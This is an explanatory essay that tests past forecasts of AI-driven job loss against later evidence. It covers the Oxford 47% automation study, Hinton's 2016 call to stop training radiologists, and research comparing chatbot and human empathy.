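Employment has grown since the 2013 Oxford study put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, and the high-risk jobs as a group also grew in the first five years. The study ranked many manual jobs among the most exposed, but robots still can't match human dexterity. Its ranking of occupations had some predictive value, though an older and simpler classification did better. The clearest sign of AI in the job figures appeared only after 2022, among people in their early twenties, mostly in work done at a computer.

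### How the 47% was calculated

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming the necessary data existed, and a 0 if it could not. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations that got a 1, including taxi drivers, cashiers and accountants. Surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

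Frey and Osborne argued that three "bottlenecks" would limit what machines could do. They chose nine O*NET ratings to represent these bottlenecks and used the ratings to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations.

| Bottleneck | Ratings | The difficulty in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped positions | Robots could not reliably recognise and handle irregular objects in cluttered places |
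| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts | Nobody could define creative value clearly enough to program it |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others | Software could not read emotions as they happened and respond sensibly |

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, designed to give similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. The program converted each occupation's score, *f*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of 0 means 50% and 0.85 means 70%.

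Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it would rank the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, because the predictions were only compared with other labels from the same experts. The classifier's predictions contradicted the labels in a few cases, such as waiters, whom the experts had labelled not automatable but the classifier gave a 94% probability of being automatable.

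The last step was to add up everyone who worked in an occupation with at least a 70% probability of automation. They made up 47% of American employment. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

The share of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on the 70% threshold. Hotel maids and delivery drivers, at 69%, just missed the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland calculated that 64% of jobs would have been at high risk with a 50% threshold, and 31% with a 90% threshold.

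### What the study claimed, and what the press made of it

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could potentially do the high-risk jobs after "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. This was a forecast of what machines would be able to do. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and listed cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons employers might not automate.

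News reports dropped the forecast's qualifications. In 2018 The Economist reported that machines could do 47% of jobs "over the next decade or two", omitting the original "perhaps". MarketWatch had gone further in September 2017, reporting that robots would take half of existing jobs in 10 to 20 years, which turned a forecast of what machines could do into a forecast of the jobs they would replace.

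The story's chart seems to have contained another mistake. Brooks (2017) read it to mean that the number of American grounds workers would fall from 1 million to 50,000, a loss of 95%. Frey and Osborne's 95% figure for groundskeepers was the probability that machines could do the job, not the share of workers who would lose it.

According to the New Statesman, President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, and one of the chief architects of Finland's basic-income trial cited the study.

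Osborne and Frey (2018) objected to how people had read their study. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, and they insisted that they had made no claim about the pace of automation. Two years later Frey told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though he repeated that a job at risk will not necessarily disappear.

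Frey and Osborne were right that they had never forecast the loss of half of all jobs. But readers had some reason to take their 2013 paper as a forecast. "The Future of Employment" called occupations with a high probability of automation "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and it offered the probabilities as a rough timeline.

### Was the total right?

The press version of the forecast was wrong at ten years and will almost certainly be wrong at twenty. *Oops*, published in 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), noted that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and that unemployment stood at 3.7%. ITIF is an advocacy think tank that has also published *Why Robots Don't Kill Jobs*, so it was not a neutral judge. It also evaluated the press version, describing the study as a forecast that 47% of jobs "would likely be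 eliminated".

Employment in the high-risk occupations is a better test of what Frey and Osborne wrote than total employment, because they considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and ignored any that technology might create. They pointed out that agriculture employed over 40% of workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%, yet the economy created other work. Coelli and Borland's figures imply that employment in the high-risk occupations, taken together, grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018. Employers were clearly not replacing half the workforce, whether or not machines could have done the work.

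The capability claim remains unsettled because nobody has checked whether machines can now do every task in each high-risk occupation. Other researchers who built on the same 70 labels got far lower totals. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. (The number of radiologists, for example, grew after AI became able to read scans.) Arntz's team used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. A later OECD study put the figure at 14% across the organization's member countries.

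Osborne and Frey replied that jobs within an occupation, such as truck driving, are too similar to explain the gap between 14% and 47%. They also pointed out that the 9% estimate took account of workers' sex, education and income, so it would rate a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from automation than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. Coelli and Borland, otherwise severe critics of the 47% estimate, agreed that differences between workers probably didn't explain the gap. They thought it arose mainly because the survey sorted jobs into only 39 broad groups. The lower estimates seem more plausible after a decade of job growth, but they were also estimates of what could be automated, and nobody has confirmed them either.

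In 2017, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee told CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and he later said this would happen within ten years. In 2019 he predicted 40% within fifteen years. When asked in March 2024 whether his first forecast still held, he called it "uncannily accurate" (Ma 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*).

Lee's reason was that generative AI had persuaded other people that the pace he had predicted was correct, which is evidence of what people believe rather than of job losses. The 2017 forecast runs until the end of 2027, but about half of the world's jobs would have to disappear in the next year for it to come true. The 2019 forecast runs until 2034. It was more cautious than the first, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's later confidence in the original figure.

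In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 1,900 experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. About 48% expected large numbers of displaced workers, and 52% expected no net loss. The majority appears to have been right. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy in American payroll records up to June 2026. Those records can't show separately how many jobs technology created and how many it destroyed, so this conclusion is based on the absence of a visible net loss.

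Rodney Brooks called the claims in the MarketWatch story "ludicrous". He asked how many robots were working as groundskeepers and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answered "ZERO" to both. This was slightly unfair, since Frey and Osborne had mentioned robots that mowed household lawns, but mowing is only one part of a groundskeeper's job. Brooks was right to reject the forecast as MarketWatch presented it. But his argument was about jobs that require a person to be physically present, and gave no reason to think that office work was safe.

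### Was the ranking right?

Frey and Osborne's study could be right about which jobs were most at risk even if it was wrong about how many were. Coelli and Borland tested this by comparing the study's probabilities of automation with employment changes in 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. They didn't expect a close match, because many things besides technology affect employment. They asked only whether the probabilities helped predict which occupations would grow more slowly.

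Occupations with a predicted automation probability of 100% grew by 6.6 percentage points less, on average, than those with a probability of 0%. But since 2003 economists had been sorting jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Once Coelli and Borland took those categories into account, the difference shrank to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Growth followed the older categories, with routine mental jobs, such as filing clerk and cashier, growing by about 1% and the other groups by 11% or 12%.

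One of the largest errors was about personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life. Frey and Osborne gave the job a 74% probability of automation. Robots still can't do most of this work, and the number of aides nearly doubled in five years to more than 2 million.

Coelli and Borland also found that occupations needing more dexterity got *higher* probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had argued that dexterity would protect a job. Coelli and Borland traced this contradiction to the experts, who took little account of dexterity when they labelled occupations. Employment did grow more slowly in the occupations that needed the least perception and manipulation than in those in the middle, as Frey and Osborne's written argument implied, although the evidence was not conclusive.

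ITIF ran a much simpler test covering 2013 to the end of 2021. It found a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. That would mean the risk scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job losses (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

Frey and Osborne's prediction was clearly wrong for insurance underwriters, ITIF's most striking example. They gave the occupation a 99% probability of automation, but the number of underwriters grew by 16.4%. ITIF described underwriters as the occupation most at risk, which is slightly wrong because Frey and Osborne ranked four others with the same probability higher, with telemarketers at the top.

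The decline in telemarketing jobs is one of the 2013 study's most successful predictions. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, matches 70 occupations to the study's risk scores. It reports that the number of telemarketers fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024.

| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Largest fall | Largest rise |
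|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | Telemarketers, −51% | Models, +131% |
| Medium | 18 | −6% | Production workers' helpers, −45% | Personal financial advisers, +29% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | Mathematicians, −16% | Prosthodontists, who replace missing teeth, +55% |

The low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. The averages count every occupation equally regardless of size, so a single outlier can shift them. Without the occupation "models", the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the medium-risk one. The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of the changes.

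Unlike the earlier tests, their working paper uses data on what people actually use AI for. Researchers had analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from 2024 and scored each occupation by how much of its work Copilot could successfully help with. Broady and colleagues chose their 70 occupations from the top and bottom of that list. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the highest-scoring occupations and fell by about 1% in the lowest-scoring ones. Heavy use of AI was therefore not associated with job losses up to 2024, though employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly in the final year.

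The Copilot scores also show a weakness in the 2013 ranking, which gave writers, editors and mathematicians probabilities of automation below 6% because their work needs originality. They are among the people AI can help most. Frey and Osborne gave developing new mathematical principles as an example of creative work that would resist automation, but AI is now proving new theorems. They did foresee that algorithms would learn to write software from large collections of code, which few people expected in 2013.

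The ranking identified clerical and telephone jobs that shrank, but the older categories had also identified them. The ranking was wrong about care work and much creative work.

### Young workers since 2022

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed payroll records for millions of workers from the company ADP and found a different pattern from the one Frey and Osborne expected. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations (those whose tasks AI can do or help with) was 19% lower than if it had changed at the same rate as employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

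*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, young people's employment has fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by 10% in the less exposed ones. The 19% is the relative gap between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it is still growing. Employment has fallen only in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work, and is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers.

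The pattern in France is similar. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming had been falling in France and the United States while the value of the industry's output rose. This is consistent with programmers, or their tools, becoming more productive.

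Other findings make it harder to blame AI for the fall in youth hiring. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no decline in early-career employment linked to firms' adoption of AI, and another that linked Copilot use to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

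The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is remote work, which makes it more expensive to train juniors. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that remote work began to spread slightly before generative AI. Jobs done at a computer are often both easy to do from home and exposed to AI, so remote work could also produce a gap that affects only the young. But it doesn't explain as well why the fall depends on whether people use AI to automate work or to assist with it. AI therefore probably caused part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

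Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would not support the 47% estimate, because Frey and Osborne expected automation to affect mainly low-skill, low-wage jobs and to spare highly educated people. But software development is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen most. By September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak.

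### Was the timing right?

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" does not end until 2033, so it is too early to judge their forecast of what machines will be able to do. But some of their judgements were about the technology of 2013. The experts rated taxi drivers 1, meaning that equipment available at the time could do the whole job if it had enough data. The first driverless taxi service open to the public did not start until 2020.

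The paper also called forklifts "imminently automatable". Broady and colleagues found that the number of industrial truck and tractor operators, the category that includes forklift drivers, rose 28% between 2019 and 2024.

Frey and Osborne predicted that automation would come in two waves. Transport, office support and factory work would go first, and creative and social work much later, after a "technological plateau". They inferred the plateau because few occupations had middling probabilities of automation. Coelli and Borland think this was probably a by-product of the method, because experts had labelled about half of the 70 example occupations automatable and the rest not, and the classifier pushed most other occupations towards a high or low probability. AI was writing essays and software before the first wave had finished, when people still drove nearly all trucks.

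The two researchers revised their views in 2023. According to Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*, they thought that if people could do a task remotely, AI could potentially do it too. The revised view fits the later figures for young programmers much better than the 2013 ranking does.

However, they declined to give a new percentage and underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’* (Meyer, 2023), Frey said that generative AI still needed "a human in the loop" and was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Three years later, AI agents were completing many research tasks without human help.

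In a Banque de France survey in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the following three years.

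## Why are there more radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast?

The United States has about 10% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Hinton was partly right about the technology, because AI now reads some kinds of scans better than most radiologists. But he was wrong about the profession, because radiologists do much more than read scans, other doctors keep ordering more scans, and payment rules still require a physician to do the final reading.

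Hinton led the University of Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and he later shared a Nobel Prize in physics. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a machine-learning conference in Toronto. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

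Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest. With the coyote comparison, he clearly implied that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. He also said that radiologist training should stop immediately.

### Can AI read scans better than a radiologist?

AI beat radiologists at single tasks early on. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of specialists. But most such tools look for one finding in one type of image. A program that checks a chest scan for lung nodules won't detect a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover an ordinary day's work. By 2021 no system could do all of this work, so the five-year version of Hinton's forecast failed.

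Much broader systems arrived in 2026. In September, the journal Science published *RADAR*, a paper on a model of the same name that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings. Alibaba's research academy and a Zhejiang University hospital developed the model and trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and doctors' reports on them. Earlier models that learned from the whole abdomen at once had tended to miss small abnormalities, so the developers copied how radiologists work and matched each organ with the part of the report about it.

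RADAR's average score on the 146 findings was 0.913, meaning that, given one scan with a finding and one without, it rates the scan with the finding as more suspicious about 91% of the time. In a test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, it was more accurate on average than 23 of them, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Another model, Neuro-VL, reads complete brain-imaging examinations and writes the reports. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) reports that Neuro-VL outperformed general-purpose and specialized medical models, although that is a lower standard than outperforming radiologists.

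General-purpose chatbots have improved quickly but are less reliable. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported a score of 57% for Gemini 3 Pro.

In a larger, 200-case version in August 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists. But the main score also depended on confidence. A confident wrong answer lost as many points as a confident right one gained, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller.

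The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them spot possible cancers.

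| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI therefore helped radiologists catch more cancers without more false alarms. The 12% fall in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial's main aim was only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Interim results also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

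Radiologists still read the mammograms in both groups, so the trial shows how well they perform with AI but doesn't test AI alone. In an earlier Swedish study that did, researchers at the Karolinska Institute found in 2023 that AI was on par with two radiologists reading screening mammograms, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

Hinton's first claim has only partly held up, even allowing ten years. AI reads screening mammograms and abdominal CT scans at least as well as most specialists, but nobody has shown that it can do so on everything a radiologist reads. General-purpose models still give too many wrong answers with high confidence.

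### Jobs, pay and training

The second claim failed. Nearly every available measure shows that demand for radiologists has grown.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active US radiologists | Up about 10% in the ten years to 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez, quoting the economist Christoph Herpfer |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Up 55% between 2016 and May 2025, to more than 400 | Lohr |
| US training places | A record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% in a year | Mousa |
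| Advertised US jobs | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing a recruitment platform |
| Average US pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Medscape |

The headcount is the weakest evidence that demand for radiologists has held up, because specialist training takes five or six years and the number of radiologists would have changed slowly even if hospitals had stopped wanting them. Pay and vacancies respond much faster, and they point to a shortage. The growth of the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff is striking because the clinic uses more than 250 AI models and radiology is among the heaviest users, but it is a single prestigious employer and grew far faster than the profession.

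The shortage of radiologists might have been worse without AI. If so, AI has reduced the number of radiologists needed, but by much less than Hinton suggested.

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad, judged by what would have happened if people had followed it. An American doctor who ignored it and started training that year would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022 and found plenty of work. If every hospital had followed it, the United States would now be missing several years' worth of new radiologists during a shortage.

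AI does give hospitals a reason to change how they train radiologists. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely hand a task to AI unless they understand it well enough to notice when the AI is wrong. Xiao Wenbo, who heads the radiology department at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, worries that junior doctors write reports of nearly senior quality with AI and fall back to junior level without it. Xiao wants them to reach their own diagnosis before they see the software's.

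### Why better image reading did not cut jobs

For most of the decade, many tools did not work well enough outside the laboratory. Mousa writes that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply its training data. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and developers often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Of the tools in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. This problem may be shrinking, since RADAR's average score fell only from 0.913 to about 0.895 at eight outside centres.

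Even an accurate tool can make doctors worse at diagnosis. Regulators approved an early form of computer-aided mammography in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using such software caught barely half of the cancers, while a group without it caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software missed, apparently because doctors took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The Swedish trial suggests that newer AI, used carefully, can avoid this problem.

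Regulation, payment rules and malpractice insurance also give American hospitals reasons to keep radiologists. Regulators require much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers worry that a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, and some policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself.

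Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and sometimes talking to patients. In the RADAR test, AI cut reading time by 30.7%. If it did the same for every scan, a radiologist with that schedule would save about 11% of the working week (0.36 × 0.307). The study is old, though, and radiologists who work remotely probably spend far more of their day on images, so AI could take over more of their work.

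Any time saved has gone into more scans. American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage explain some of the increase, but faster reading can also create demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity on CT scans at one Vancouver hospital rose by 98% within a year. Waiting times for results roughly halved, and doctors began to order scans they would once have considered too slow. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

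The tools' weak performance is enough to explain why few radiologists lost work before about 2025. As the tools improve, payment rules, liability and rising demand must account for more of why radiologists keep their jobs.

### Was the forecast better than it looks?

Hinton partly withdrew the forecast in 2025. In an email to Lohr, he wrote that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This is a reasonable defence of the first claim but not of the other two, because nobody listening in 2016 could have taken "stop training radiologists" as a remark about image analysis alone.

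Gans makes a more careful case for Hinton by separating his prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task lay within Hinton's expertise, and Gans considers it right in direction. The advice depended on regulation, insurance and the content of the job, which lay outside his expertise. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, made much the same point in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

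Gans admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. But for their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, he and two colleagues examined radiologists' work and identified five tasks that would still need people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do these tasks. Their forecast has aged much better than Hinton's, and they didn't need to understand AI better than he did to make it.

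To conclude that hospitals would need fewer radiologists because AI can read scans, Hinton would have had to know how much of the job is reading, whether cheaper reading leads to more scans, and who is allowed to sign the report. Much of this information was public before his remark, including the study of radiologists' time, the experience with digital images and the disappointing mammography software.

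Gans also takes radiology's survival as a reason to worry less about other jobs, since radiology looked unusually exposed to AI. That inference is weak if radiologists have kept their jobs because of the rules. No law requires a licensed person to sign off on computer code, and employment of young software developers has fallen.

### What could still change

Some hospital managers would already like to use fewer radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that if regulations allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Katz and disagrees, arguing that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any large scale.

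AI is most likely to start replacing radiologists in screening mammography, because the task is narrow and the evidence is strong. If Medicare began to pay for readings that no physician had checked, and insurers agreed to cover them, hospitals could cut staffing costs almost immediately. The clearest sign that AI was replacing radiologists would be falling pay and fewer vacancies while the number of scans kept rising. Hinton would then have been right about the direction, as he maintains, but the change would have come later than the ten years he allowed.

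## Did empathy and social skill stay beyond machines?

Machines can now express empathy in writing. Readers usually find a chatbot's reply to a worried patient more empathic than a doctor's, which many people who predicted mass automation had thought impossible. Most people still prefer a human when they can choose, but about one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. It is too early to say whether caring jobs are safe from automation, and nobody knows how to test whether machines feel anything.

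### Why forecasters exempted caring work

Kai-Fu Lee, the venture capitalist who expected AI to replace half of all jobs, thought creative and caring work would survive. Lee (2018) argued in the TED talk *How AI can save our humanity* that AI "can optimize but not create" and that compassion, love and empathy are "things that AI cannot do". Lee wanted society to use the wealth from automation to create caring jobs, including ten times as many teaching posts.

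That September, in *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* on the American radio station WBUR, Lee said that nurses, nannies, teachers, social workers, psychiatrists and "even salespeople" were safe. He expected many people to move into such work, until it became the biggest group of jobs. Lee (2019) made the strongest version of the claim the following January in Time magazine, writing in *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood. Here's How We Can Protect Workers* that these jobs were not at risk at all. He added that even if AI faked compassion, "nobody would want a chatbot telling them they have cancer".

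Economists made more careful versions of the argument. In 2014, David Autor of MIT told a conference of central bankers that many jobs would resist automation for the next few decades because their routine tasks were "too intertwined" with interpersonal skills (Kiersz, 2015). David Deming found that nearly all American job growth since 1980 had been in occupations that rely fairly heavily on social skills, according to NBER's summary of his paper, *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015). Frey and Osborne had also counted social intelligence among the bottlenecks to automation.

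Lee's argument contains four separate claims, and they have aged differently.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot produce replies that people find empathic | Failed, for written replies |
| People will reject empathy that they know comes from a machine | Mixed |
| Machines do not feel | Still open |
| Caring jobs are therefore safe | Still open, though the reasoning has failed |

### Can a machine write an empathic reply?

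When Lee gave his talk, no AI system could hold a proper conversation. ChatGPT came out less than four years after his Time article, and researchers soon compared its replies with those of doctors.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. Most used real questions from patients, and in 14 of the studies the raters did not know who had written which reply. Chatbots got significantly higher ratings for empathy in 13 of the 15. In the best-known study, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies to questions on a public forum as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' replies.

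Howcroft's team could combine the results of 13 studies, and found that ChatGPT's replies were rated more empathic by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, which the team put at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot reply scores higher than about 81% of human replies, and a randomly chosen chatbot reply has a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a randomly chosen human one.

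The advantage varied widely. It was 2.08 standard deviations for replies to patients' complaints, but only 0.15 for questions to neurologists. Both exceptions were in dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies well above those of ChatGPT-3.5. Laypeople also rated the dermatologists higher, but that difference could be due to chance. In the other, dermatologists used more empathic phrases overall than Med-PaLM 2, a medical question-answering model that had not been instructed to be empathic, though the model used more phrases that expressed compassion.

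A later review draws mostly on the same evidence, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, 2026) covers ten studies and reports that AI did better on empathy in five of six direct comparisons. The average advantage, based on four studies, was 1.02 standard deviations. Howcroft's team had already included six of the ten studies, and three of the four used to calculate the average.

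In the study where AI did not outscore doctors, raters made 1,578 comparisons between ChatGPT and specialists in bowel disease, and gave them practically identical scores for empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). In excerpts from consultations with several exchanges, they found ChatGPT less empathic than the doctors. Writing a single sympathetic reply is easier than holding a conversation, in which the listener has to notice how the other person's mood changes.

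The studies have other weaknesses. All of them compared only text, leaving out tone of voice, facial expression and touch. Nearly all the raters were judging replies to somebody else. Fourteen of the 15 studies in Howcroft's review used their own unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. Howick (2025) wrote in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters had used validated tools, but the review Howick co-wrote shows that only one study did.

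The doctors were also short of time. On the public forum, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. When researchers asked for brief replies to questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Howick blames working conditions, noting that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and that at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. This explains why machines beat them so easily, but it does not make Lee's claim right, because the doctors patients actually see work under these conditions.

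People with more time and training narrow the gap without closing it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants rated ChatGPT's replies about 0.8 points higher than those of student assistants on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's lead shrank to about 0.2 points in another experiment, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies other people had picked out as highly empathic.

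Wenger and colleagues also addressed the problem of outside raters by asking 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives, then sending them replies to one or two of these. Participants still rated the AI's replies about a quarter of a point more empathic than the human ones, and felt more heard by them. But the human replies came from paid strangers, and a friend who knew the person might have done better.

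In 2019 the Topol Review, a plan for technology in Britain's health service, called empathy and compassion an "essential human skill" that AI could not replicate. The claim described the AI of 2019 reasonably well, but it proved wrong about written replies within about four years.

### Do people reject empathy from a machine?

In most of these comparisons, readers did not know that a machine had written the reply. Lee predicted that people would not want a machine's compassion, so the better test is how readers respond when they know a machine wrote it.

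*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. Being told that a person wrote the reply made the most difference when the reply emphasised sharing the participant's feelings or caring about them.

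*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people found medical advice modestly more empathic, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought a human had written it. They rated advice attributed to a human working with AI no higher than advice attributed to AI alone.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found an even smaller penalty. In the study, 641 people read advice written for a friend facing a break-up, and the researchers varied both the real author and the label. The labels made no significant difference. Advice correctly labelled as AI-written scored 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.64 for advice correctly labelled as human-written. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to sound human and had selected the texts that seemed most human, which may have weakened the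 label's effect. AI also had no advantage on one question, whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) suggests that the results fit together if readers judge a reply and its source separately. Readers usually rate AI's replies higher but prefer a human source, so the two judgements can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which participants felt equally heard by AI and by people when both were accurately labelled.

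People still prefer a human when they have a choice. In four experiments, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or an AI, and told them the truth about the source. Participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, so they clearly preferred humans but still chose AI in about four cases out of ten. They rated the AI replies higher than the human ones. These ratings may slightly overstate the quality of AI's replies, because participants rated only replies from the source they had picked, and may have picked AI when they thought it would suit the situation.

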